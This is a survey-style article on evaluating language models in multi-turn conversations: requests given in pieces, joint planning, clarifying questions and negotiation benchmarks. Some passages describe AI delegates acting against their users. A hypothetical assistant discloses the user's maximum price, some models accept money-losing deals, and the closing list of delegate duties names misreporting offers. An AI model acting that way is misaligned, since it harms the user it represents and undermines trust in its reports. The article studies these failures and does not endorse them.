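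They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, though chance probably accounts for some of that because each failed conversation got about six new tries. More than half of the individual replacements changed nothing. The harm seems to come from particular replies rather than from the assistant's contributions in general.

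The recap condition suggests that scattering requirements across messages also lowers scores. On the four pass/fail tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 with sharded instructions, 76.6 with a recap and 90.9 with concatenated shards. The recap gains 17.5 points by putting the requirements in one message, even though all the old answers remain. The other 14 points are probably lost because the old answers are still in view. If scattered requirements and misleading replies both do harm, erasing the replies would leave a good part of the problem unsolved.

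Reminders during the conversation helped less. Snowball messages brought GPT-4o's score to 65.3. Telling the model in its instructions that the user might leave things out and that it could ask questions raised the score by only about one point. Training models to ask questions is a separate approach that belongs with joint planning.

### Whether newer models still lose accuracy

The newest of the 15 models, such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the spring of 2025, and their developers have replaced them several times since. Two studies from the second half of 2026 measured pure disclosure in newer models and also included conditions in which the user's goal changes. Their results look contradictory.

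In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the Intent-Eval benchmark from 414 of Laban and colleagues' pass/fail tasks. Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 91.73% with the complete request to 55.43% when the same request arrived in pieces, about the same relative loss as in 2025. Tack and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT 5.5 fell only from 99% to 96% on grade-school math, a difference of six problems out of 200. Both studies took their math problems from GSM8K, so the subject matter can't explain the difference.

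| Math test | Chen and colleagues | Tack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 103 | 200 |
| First message | The goal only | The goal and at least one detail |
| Later messages | One shard each | The remaining details, over two messages |
| User's wording | A language model told to be "lazy" and brief | Templates that keep every value exact |
| Answer scored | The last one | The last one |
| Example | GPT-5.6 Luna, 95.2% to 76.7% | GPT 5.5, 99% to 96% |

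The number of pieces is probably only a minor part of the explanation. Laban and colleagues' instructions have three to five shards on average, not many more than three messages, and in their experiment two pieces were enough to cause trouble. The content of the messages differs more. A conversation in Chen and colleagues' test opens with only a goal, such as working out what a chef spent on onions, which gives the model nothing to calculate with. Their simulator may also answer a question with "I don't know" if no shard covers it. Tack and colleagues' user supplies a detail immediately and adds the rest in full sentences, with phrases like "I forgot to mention" that show the earlier request was incomplete.

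Neither study ran the other's models, so differences between the models could also explain the gap. GPT-5.2, however, has been tested in both kinds of conversation. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu and colleagues used a version of the 2025 simulation, and the model's math score fell from 94.5% to 69.6%. In Tack and colleagues' seven-turn conversations, where the user also revises details and switches tasks, it fell from 99% to 83%. The drop was larger in Liu and colleagues' simulation, which should have been easier. Tack and colleagues ran the model at its default reasoning setting, and Liu and colleagues may have used less reasoning, which could explain part of the difference. The rest most likely comes from how the simulated user behaves.

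Math also showed the smallest loss of Tack and colleagues' four tests. With two disclosures, GPT 5.5 fell from 80% to 76% on database queries, from 86% to 80% on SWE-bench's coding problems and from 65% to 46% on BrowseComp+, a set of research questions that a model answers by searching documents. The coding drop amounts to three problems out of 50 and could be noise, but the 19-point drop in search is substantial. An agent that starts searching with only one of several clues may go far in the wrong direction before the next message arrives. Retrieval doesn't seem to prevent the problem in general. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a gap between full and sharded questions without document retrieval and with every retrieval method it compared, partly because a question in pieces leads the retriever to different documents.

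The drop in accuracy on Intent-Eval likewise varied widely between tasks. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy fell from 87% to 75% in Code, from 94% to 64% in Math, from 95% to 46% in Actions and from 91% to 39% in Database. Several recent models lost only a few points in Code, with GPT-5.6 Luna falling from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%. In the 2025 test, GPT-4.1 lost 24 points on essentially the same tasks, even though that test counted its best attempt instead of its last. This looks like real progress, perhaps because developers have trained recent models heavily on long coding sessions.

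The Database scores are harder to interpret. Five of the eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks when the request came in pieces. GPT-4.1 had scored 46% in 2025. Models this different shouldn't all score about the same. The most likely reason is that some of the tasks, as the simulated user presents them, don't lead to the query that the verifier checks for. If so, the test itself causes part of the fall from 91.73% to 55.43%, and that part would remain however much the models improved.

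### Misread intent as the cause

Liu and colleagues blame misread intent for these failures, not unreliability. To make the argument precise, they split the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, into two factors:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The sum runs over the possible intents I. P(R | I) describes how the model carries out a given intent, which depends on its skill and shouldn't change when the request is split across several messages. P(I | C) describes how well the model infers the intent from the conversation, and this is the factor they expect to get worse.

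On their account, guessing early is reasonable behavior. Developers train assistants to be helpful, so a model that gets half a request answers it as a typical user would probably want. The trouble starts with the next message. When the user adds a fragment without objecting to the answer, the model takes this as approval of its guesses, although the user may only have been continuing the request. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models won't fix this, because they only become better at predicting the typical user. As evidence, they point out that weak and strong models in the 2025 study lost about the same share of their performance. (They give the loss as about 60%, but that is the share the models kept.)

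A weakness of the argument is that it depends on information missing from the conversation, yet by the last turn of a sharded conversation the user has stated every requirement. The concatenated condition confirms that the shards together contain enough information. A model may well fail to combine them, but that would be a failure to interpret what the user wrote. Better training could reduce such failures, and the recent Code results suggest that it already has.

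Their remedy puts a second model, the *Mediator*, between the user and the assistant. The Mediator reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice, which the assistant then answers. It follows a short list of rules, which another model, the *Refiner*, writes by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions they came from. The Refiner uses five examples per task, which Liu and colleagues leave out of the test. No model needs retraining. They tested the method on the four pass/fail tasks and put the shards in a fixed, logical order, in case a confusing order had caused some of the failures. It probably hadn't caused many, since GPT-4o-mini averaged 53.6% with the shards in this order, close to its 50.4% in the original study.

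| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded, with Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The Mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss. Two memory aids helped GPT-4o-mini far less. A summary of the conversation brought its score to 54.7%, and Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, brought it to 56.5%. Forgetting therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem.

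These results don't settle which diagnosis is right. Under one of the Refiner's rules, the Mediator collects facts only from the user's messages and ignores what the assistant said, which is also the remedy one would choose if the problem were excessive trust in early answers. In the experiment by Li, Li and colleagues, erasing the assistant's replies gained about 3 points, while rewriting the user's messages as one request gained more than 20. The models and details differ, but the comparison favors Liu and colleagues' view that assembling the request is the harder part. It isn't always hard, though. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two disclosures in math.

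It is unclear how well the Mediator would work outside the simulation. Another of its rules is to assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. This suits a simulated user who never complains about a wrong answer. But the developers in the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected often complained, so their silence may mean that the work was fine.

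### Condensing the history

A related remedy shortens the conversation instead of restating the request. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs in the background while the user is typing. After four turns, a language model called the *Condenser* rewrites them as a single exchange, keeping the user's exact words where they matter and dropping irrelevant turns. From the sixth turn on, the assistant sees this condensed exchange and the original fifth turn, and the process repeats as the conversation grows. A simple rule, the *Decider*, stops the Condenser when the user has written more than 1,000 tokens in those four turns and the assistant's replies keep returning to the same material, since a shorter version might lose something important.

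In ten-turn conversations, the Condenser shortened the history that the assistant has to read by up to 72%, which lowers cost and makes replies start sooner. The Condenser uses tokens itself, but it still reduces the total in longer conversations.

The evidence for better answers is weaker. On the four pass/fail tasks in sharded form, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 86.8% in Actions, 83.5% to 84.8% in Math, 74.7% to 77.3% in Code and 77.0% to 79.4% in Database. But few Database conversations were long enough to condense, so their average history shrank only from 105 tokens to 104. Since accuracy rose there with almost no condensation, chance alone may produce gains of that size. Over all ten datasets, the reduction in tokens was statistically significant, but the change in performance was not (p = 0.118), and performance fell slightly on some datasets.

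Condensation seems to help somewhat. Singh and colleagues tried it with 13 assistants in conversations of six or more turns and report an improvement for every one, including 3.3% for GPT-5. It helped more, by up to 7 points, when they inserted turns that were related to the topic but irrelevant to the task, which are common in real conversations. A plain request for a summary did worse than the Condenser's instructions, often because the summary left out something the user had asked for. This may be why summaries did so little in Liu and colleagues' test.

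Singh and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, which Laban and colleagues had also tested. Without any condensation, the model solved 77% of the sharded database tasks in one study and 35% in the other. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Singh and colleagues used only part of the data and treated the sharded conversations as a static dataset, whereas in the original test a simulated user chose and reworded each shard in response to the assistant. But the gap of 42 points for one model on one kind of task is larger than the average loss that sharding is supposed to cause.

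## Working out a joint plan when each side knows part of the problem

In the sharded conversations, the user knew the whole request from the start and could have typed it in one message. In joint planning, the user can't do this because the assistant has some of the necessary information. In the earlier example of a dinner for guests arriving by train, the user knows the arrival times and the assistant can see the free tables, so neither can state the whole problem until they have talked. Unlike the parties in bargaining, they have no reason to hide anything. The hard part is deciding what to tell the other side, what to ask, and when they know enough to act.

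### Grounding

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people in conversation add to their *common ground*, the knowledge and beliefs they share and know that they share. This process, called *grounding*, succeeds when both people believe that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for their current purposes. A contribution is therefore complete only when the listener has accepted the speaker's message by giving some evidence of understanding, such as "uh huh" or a reply that fits. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". In Clark and Brennan's account, he hadn't succeeded in asking his question until she had checked what it was.

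The dinner example shows what each move does. The user asks for a table on the evening the guests arrive, and the assistant *asks* when the last train gets in, which it can't look up. The user says 6:50. The assistant *confirms* this by repeating that everyone will be at the station by 6:50, so the user can catch a mistake before anything depends on it. It then *proposes* 8:30, explaining that the restaurant is 25 minutes away and has tables only at 7:00 and 8:30. The user now has the assistant's half of the information and a plan to accept or reject. The user then notices that 6:50 is when the first train arrives, and that the last one gets in at 7:40. This *repair* corrects a time both had accepted, and the assistant checks that 8:30 still works.

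People seem to limit the total effort they put into working together. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) studied how pairs settle on a description of something. One person offers a description, and the two repair, expand or replace it until both accept it, while trying to keep their joint effort low. A rough description followed by one correction can take less effort than a perfect description, so a good collaborator doesn't have to check everything.

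Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for these moves in logs of people talking to assistants built on OpenAI models. Users repaired a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ, an older dataset in which a person plays the assistant. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if the user's previous message had done so.

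Their best-known finding is that the models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification. These people were the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of their messages, compared with 2% for the models. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only about 2% of their messages. The tasks differ between datasets, and a language model assigned the labels with moderate accuracy. Still, the logs are better evidence that models say too much, and that users often have to correct them, than that models ask too rarely.

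### Private-information games

Logs can't show whether a better conversation would have produced a better result. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly with five two-player games. Two copies of the same model play together, and each sees information that the other can't. Because both models play as well as they can, no program has to imitate a human user. Each game has a correct answer that a verifier can check.

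| Game | What the players see | What they must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | One position each, from the same game | Which position came earlier |
| COVR | One photograph each | The answer to a question about both photographs |
| MD3 | One player sees a photograph, the other sees six | Which of the six it is, if any |
| Tangram | One player sees a geometric shape, the other sees four | Which of the four it is, if any |
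| Name-game | One table each, listing 9, 16 or 25 people | Which person is in both tables |

Each player may write up to 128 tokens in total, excluding private reasoning. Eisenstein and colleagues test conversations of 2, 4, 8 or 16 messages, counting both players' messages. With two messages, one player summarizes what it sees and the other immediately answers. With 16, each player gets eight messages of 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words each.

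The two-message game is the baseline, and it is a stricter test of collaboration than a complete prompt. In the sharded conversations, the score on the complete prompt was an upper limit, so a model could fall short of it while still collaborating fairly well. The two-message score is closer to a lower limit, because the information is already split between the players, the token budget is the same, and the players could use 16 messages to do the same thing by sending the summary in pieces while the other player waits. Their score should therefore never fall as the number of messages grows, and a pair that scores below the baseline would have done better with only two messages. The score should rise if the players use the replies to decide what to say next, for example by asking which way a bird is facing when two of the photographs show similar birds.

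Eisenstein and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of each game with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Qwen-VL 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They ran the Gemini models with and without reasoning before each reply. In most cases, more messages didn't help.

- *MD3 and Tangram.* Every model did worse as the number of messages grew, mainly because the players stopped too early. In MD3, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four messages on average when it could have used 16, although the prompt encouraged the guesser to ask rather than guess.
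- *COVR.* Scores were mostly flat. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.5% with two messages to 58.8% with 16. Without thinking, it rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, so conversation may partly substitute for private reasoning.
- *Chess.* The thinking models did best, and at eight messages Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 91.4% and Flash 83.4%. Without thinking, the Gemini models improved somewhat with more messages. GPT-4o and the two open models stayed near 50%, which is chance.
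- *Name-game.* Scores rose substantially, but mostly because more messages allowed more guesses. The players tended to name one person per message until they hit a match. A simple program that proposes people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking in the 16-message game.

In a further experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues held the length of each message constant, so that more messages also meant more tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash still showed no consistent improvement with more messages in COVR, MD3 or Tangram, so the awkwardness of short messages is unlikely to explain the earlier result. Nobody has published results on these games for the strongest current models, which may well do better.

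The games also differ in how much conversation helps. In chess, a player can count the pieces on its board and report the total. Since pieces only ever leave the board, the position with more pieces is almost always the earlier one. Two messages are then enough, so a flat score would be weak evidence about a model's ability to collaborate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that found this strategy, and it sometimes miscounted. The image games are better evidence because the player describing the picture doesn't know what the alternatives look like.

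#### The comparison with people

In an earlier dataset, pairs of people playing a version of MD3 picked the right photograph 86–91% of the time, more often than any of the models. But they played under different conditions: they spoke aloud, had no word limit, and tried to solve as many examples as they could in five minutes. Having more photographs to choose from made their game harder, but they never had to consider that none of them matched, which made it easier.

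Eisenstein and colleagues also conclude that people used fewer tokens, but this is less certain than the difference in accuracy. A human dialogue averaged about 60 words over five or six messages, while the models typically used fewer than 50 tokens per player. At about 1.3 tokens per word, the human average is about 78 tokens for the pair, compared with typically fewer than 100 for two models. The people still had a real exchange in those few words, with a median of five words per message, and often said "okay" or "um".

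The models may make some of their errors because they agree with each other too readily, although Eisenstein and colleagues argue against this explanation. Their evidence comes from the chess games, where one player often suggested an answer before the pair had committed to it. The suggestions that partners accepted were right 90% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 95% for Pro. But most suggestions were right to begin with, and partners accepted wrong ones about half the time for Pro and more often for Flash.

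### When a question is worth asking

A collaborator who asks about everything is also a poor one. Decision theory offers a rule for when to ask: the *value of information* of a question is how much better the asker expects to do after hearing the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to assistants. Let V be the expected value of the best action given what the assistant believes now, and let V(y) be the same quantity after it hears answer y, which has probability p(y). The assistant should ask if

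Σ p(y) × V(y) − V > c

where c is what the question costs the user.

In the dinner example, suppose that the assistant must book either the 7:00 or the 8:30 table and can't change the booking later. The guests are either early enough for 7:00 or too late for it, and the evening is worth the following to the user, in arbitrary points:

| Booking | Guests arrive early | Guests arrive late |
|---|---|---|
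| 7:00 | 10 | 0 |
| 8:30 | 6 | 10 |

If the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that they arrive early, booking 7:00 scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average and booking 8:30 scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2. Without asking, it would book 8:30. If it asks about the trains, it can choose the right table in either case and get 10 points, which is 2.8 more. Asking loses 1 point, so it should ask.

If the chance of an early arrival is 95%, booking 7:00 is worth 9.5 points. Asking first could add at most 0.5, so the assistant should book without asking. If the dinner were ten times as important, the same question could add up to 5 points, and the assistant should ask. A confidence threshold would not distinguish these cases, because the assistant is equally confident in both.

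A question can also remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the plan. The assistant may not know whether the guests are coming from Boston or Philadelphia, but if both trains arrive at the same time, the answer can't change the booking.

The rule requires probabilities, which Dong and colleagues have the model estimate. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did poorly when each question carried a large penalty. In a version of Twenty Questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while an assistant that never asked anything scored 0. A perfect calculation would never do worse than asking nothing, so the model must have overestimated what it would learn.

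A model can also learn what a user wants by acting on a guess, since a user who sees a wrong guess will often correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that takes this into account. Before each reply, the model lists several things the user might mean. It then simulates the user's answer to a question and the user's correction of a guess, and picks whichever option looks better after allowing for the burden of each. On ambiguous factual questions, the model asked fewer questions with REVOIR when the simulated user could correct its answers. The total number of questions and corrections also fell, whereas it rose with every other method compared.

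REVOIR also did well on a household benchmark in which an agent cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had other users' preferences as examples. A model trained specifically to ask questions asked about five times as many but satisfied only 44% of the preferences. More reasoning alone didn't produce this behavior. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, the model asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

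The rule may also describe people. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models human clarification questions in terms of expected regret, with people weighing the risk of acting on a wrong interpretation against the downsides of asking.

### Training assistants to collaborate

Developers usually train assistants by rewarding each reply on its own merits. A clarifying question does badly under such a scheme, as it does in a single-turn test. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for what happens afterward. When the model writes a candidate reply, a user simulator continues the conversation from that point several times, usually for a couple of turns. The reward for the reply is the average score of these continuations:

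reward(reply) = average of [task success − length penalty + interactivity]

The length penalty grows with the number of tokens in the conversation. An LLM judge rates interactivity, or how engaging and collaborative the assistant is. A question that leads to a better document two turns later now scores higher than a hasty draft.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on document writing, coding and math. They compared the trained model with the original model and with the original model given a prompt that encourages it to ask questions.

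| Model | Documents (similarity to target) | Coding (% passed) | Math (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

The reported average improvement over the prompted model is 18.5%, but this is a relative gain on low scores. In math, it amounts to eight more problems solved out of 200. Interactivity rose much more, from 46 to 92 out of 100 for documents, but the reward included a rating of interactivity.

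CollabLLM's tendency to ask questions carried over to a task it wasn't trained on, though it didn't ask very selectively. On a set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a document with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and finished 10.4% sooner. This is stronger evidence than the simulated scores, because real users can get bored or annoyed. However, the study tested only writing, where much of what the user wants is a matter of taste.

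Zeng and colleagues try to spare the user from making corrections. In each round, their assistant chooses to ask a question, write a draft or submit its latest draft. When it writes a draft, it also predicts the user's reply. If the predicted reply contains a complaint, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it. In training, a simulated user replies to every draft, including the discarded ones, and the assistant learns to predict those replies. At the same time, reinforcement learning on the return described earlier trains its other decisions.

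They trained Qwen3 8B on three kinds of task, with the larger Qwen3 32B as the user:

| Model | Math | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Draft and revise, without training on user replies | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of learning to predict the user, which adds one to four points and reduces the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. The gains are modest, and the coding scores have a standard error of about three points. The predictions clearly improved, with word overlap between predicted and actual replies rising from 14% to 44% in coding. But the assistant learned to predict feedback from one language model simulating the user. In math, this simulated user can also tell whether an answer is right, which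 many real users can't.

Predicting a reply can catch a misread requirement, but it can't supply a fact that only the user knows. The trained assistant's behavior fits this. It never asked questions in math, where the problem is fully stated, and rarely asked in coding, but about a third of its choices in writing were questions. Its scores fell when Zeng and colleagues encouraged it to ask more by making its choices more random during training. In math, questions rose to 22% of its choices and its score fell by seven points. In writing, where questions can uncover new information, the score barely changed. This shows that asking indiscriminately does harm, though well-chosen questions could still help.

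Both groups trained only some of the skills that joint planning requires. In their tasks the user has hidden requirements, but the assistant has no private facts, such as which tables are free, so it never has to decide which facts the user needs to hear. The private-information games would be a natural test of whether the training carries over, but neither group ran them.

### Whether users want to be asked

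Users in Wu and colleagues' study praised CollabLLM for asking about things they hadn't considered, and one user of the original model complained that it just agreed with everything. A user of the prompted assistant complained about repetition, saying that it "asked me the same questions over and over", and that group took longer to finish than CollabLLM's users. These results partly support the common objection that questions annoy people, who would prefer a good guess they can correct. The value-of-information rule also favors guessing when a mistake is easy to fix.

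In an experiment by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), described in *Is That Clear?*, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the other half got a recommendation immediately. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the wrong ones.

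Participants were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about than a mistake elsewhere, even though their answer had nothing to do with the broken requirement. In the smart-lock task, for instance, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally or have someone do it, while the task required installation within a week. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the exchange gave participants evidence that the assistant had understood them, and they seem to have assumed it had also understood things it never confirmed.

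Zheng and colleagues used good questions, picking the best of three candidates for each topic. Users would probably react differently to ten vague ones. The recommendations were also based on the participants' answers, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from better matches. But neither point explains why people checked less carefully for requirements stated in the task. Measuring only satisfaction would have made these questions look successful and hidden the additional errors that users accepted.

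## Bargaining when interests differ

Both parties in a negotiation want a deal but prefer different terms, so the openness that helps in joint planning can cost one of them money. To judge a model's bargaining, an evaluator needs to know whether it reached a deal, what terms it got, and whom it represented.

### One sale, several scores

Suppose the assistant negotiates with the restaurant's manager over a set menu for the party of twelve. The manager will accept no less than $60 a head, and the user will pay no more than $100. These limits are the two sides' *reservation values*, and each side knows only its own. A side's *surplus* is what it gains compared with having no deal. At a price of p dollars a head, the user's surplus is 100 − p and the restaurant's is p − 60, so the two always add up to 40.

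The *agreement rate*, or deal rate, is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. *Efficiency* is the share of the available surplus that the two sides realize between them. The user's *share of surplus* is the part that goes to the user, here (100 − p) / 40, and it counts as zero if there is no deal. Three invented assistants, with ten such negotiations each, show how far these measures can diverge:

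| Assistant | Results | Agreement rate | Efficiency | User's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten deals at $95 | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| B | Ten deals at $70 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| C | Eight deals at $70, two failures | 80% | 80% | 60% |

A and B reach agreement equally often, but B's user keeps six times as much as A's. They are also equally efficient, because when two sides bargain only over price, any deal between their limits realizes the whole surplus. C fails to close a fifth of its deals but still does much better for its user than A.

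A high agreement rate can be a bad sign. If the manager's minimum were $110, no price would suit both sides, and the right result would be no deal. An assistant that agreed to $112 would leave the user $12 a head worse off than walking away would.

Now suppose B tells the manager that the user can pay up to $100. A manager who believes this has no reason to accept $70. The price rises to $100 and the user's surplus falls from $30 to zero, but the negotiation still counts as a fully efficient agreement.

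### Why the other side has to respond

A single-turn test could show the assistant the manager's opening price and ask for a reply, but the quality of the reply depends on what the manager does next. Suppose the manager opens at $95 and, after each refusal, lowers the price by a fifth of its remaining distance to $60. The next three prices are $88, $82.40 and $77.92. Accepting the opening price leaves the user a surplus of $5, while accepting after three refusals leaves about $22. But if the manager had another party waiting for the room, the same refusals could end the negotiation.

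Each side can also infer from the other's offers how much further it might go. An assistant that jumps from $65 to $85 probably has room to go higher, and a manager who notices will concede more slowly. A static test can't show how each side responds to the other's offers, so bargaining needs an interactive evaluation.

### Counterpart or delegate

A model can bargain as the user's *counterpart*, against the person typing, or as the user's *delegate*, with someone else on the user's behalf. It is a counterpart when, for example, a restaurant runs the assistant and the user asks it for a discount. Skill at getting a good price helps the user only if the model is a delegate. A delegate also has to collaborate with the user by learning what they want, respecting their limits and reporting honestly. If the user gives the delegate one instruction and waits, all the haggling takes place within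 a single turn.

Most published tests put a model against another model or a program, so they provide little evidence of how people fare against a model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites one experiment in which people played retailers and models played their suppliers. The models reproduced many patterns of bargaining between people, but they behaved stably only when the researchers told them what minimum profit to accept.

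### Strategic skill

The older test beds are now mainly of historical interest. In Deal or No Deal (2017), two players divide books, hats and balls, which they value differently. In CraigslistBargain (2018), a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of an item in a classified ad, and its designers separated the choice of a move from its wording. NegotiationArena (2024) put language models into several games, including a sale and the division of $100. In all three, researchers looked mainly at the final deal, and it is hard to tell why a model did badly when its opponent's strategy is unspecified.

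*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with TERMS-Bench, in which models negotiate against a program. The program has a hidden reservation value, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. It chooses each move from these settings and the earlier offers, using a fixed formula with some randomness, and GPT-5.2 only puts the move into words. Each model bargains over a price in the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which have no price that suits both sides.

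Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their shares of surplus differed widely:

| Agent | Possible deals closed (%) | Share of surplus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 69.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 60.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Simple program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9 | 38.7 |

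At the same shares, Claude Opus 4.6 would pay about $72 for the restaurant menu and Doubao about $79, although Doubao closed slightly more deals. The best model got about 77% of what the best possible strategy would get against this program. When no acceptable price existed, 12 models never agreed to a deal, and the other model agreed to one in 600 negotiations.

The models made little use of what they could learn about the counterpart. All 13 did worse, by one to six percentage points of surplus, when the program's messages contained genuine clues to its stance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much. The effect shrank when the researchers replaced the abstract prices with real Amazon price data, so it may depend on the set-up. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 closed the whole gap to the best strategy when it knew the program's hidden settings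 for certain, but only 1% of the gap when it had the correct probabilities for them. Most of a bargainer's information is uncertain, and the model seems to have trouble acting on such information.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found no trade-off between closing deals and getting good terms among five frontier models in 15,000 negotiations, although the results above might suggest one. The best model opened with extreme offers, conceded gradually, and had both the highest share of surplus and the highest deal rate. The most accommodating model had the lowest of both when it was the buyer. Because the study compared only five models, it is weak evidence about which habit produced these results.

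The trade-off did appear when they trained two smaller models. Imitating good negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of surplus but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but lost some of the surplus, because the reward didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a losing deal.

#### The cost of delay

When agents negotiate only a price, any sale is fully efficient, so testing whether they waste value requires a more complex problem. In Liang and Xu's study, a buyer and a seller negotiate how many units to order and what to pay in total. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, each consisting of one offer and the response to it.

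Each side's *discount factor* determines how much value a profit loses as bargaining continues. With a factor of 0.9, a profit loses 10% of its value with each round after the first, so $30 agreed in the third round is worth 30 × 0.9² = $24.30. Both agents know both factors. Liang and Xu compare the agents with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly after every offer.

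The main experiment covers 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models played both sides. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and realized 95.4% of the available surplus before discounting. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and the delay reduced efficiency to 66.2%.

| Models | Rounds | Efficiency (%) | Efficiency after discounting (%) | Deals that lose money for one side (%) |
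|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9 | 65.3 | 0.0 |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4 | 68.0 | 0.6 |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0 | 65.4 | 19.2 |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100.0 | 96.4 | n/a |

Stronger models found better contracts but took longer, and the three tiers are almost equal after discounting. The agents finished slightly sooner when delay reduced payoffs more. They took 3.39 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9 for both sides and 2.63 rounds with a factor of 0.4 for the buyer, which is still about twice the equilibrium number.

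How much this matters outside the experiment depends on what the parties actually lose with each extra round. Two models can exchange offers in seconds, so a firm that needs a contract by next week loses nothing from two extra rounds. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. The loss-making contracts are a more practical concern, though a simple profit check would catch them. The flagship models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, made no such contracts.

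High agreement rates are common in other set-ups too. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports a small trial in which two models reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of free-form negotiations, and in all negotiations that followed a fixed protocol. None of these tests includes a user for the model to consult or report to, so they measure strategic skill rather than collaboration.

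### What a delegate owes the user

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tests the relationship with the user directly. The benchmark borrows from the law of agency, in which an *agent* acts for a *principal*, here the user. It turns five legal duties into checks on the record of a negotiation:

- *Loyalty*: don't accept terms worse than the user's current limit.
- *Obedience*: don't exceed the authority the user has given, and ask first where the instructions require it.
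- *Confidentiality*: don't reveal the user's limit, weaknesses or sensitive facts.
- *Candor*: don't make false claims on the user's behalf or misreport an offer to the user.
- *Diligence*: pursue the available remedies if the other side refuses to move.

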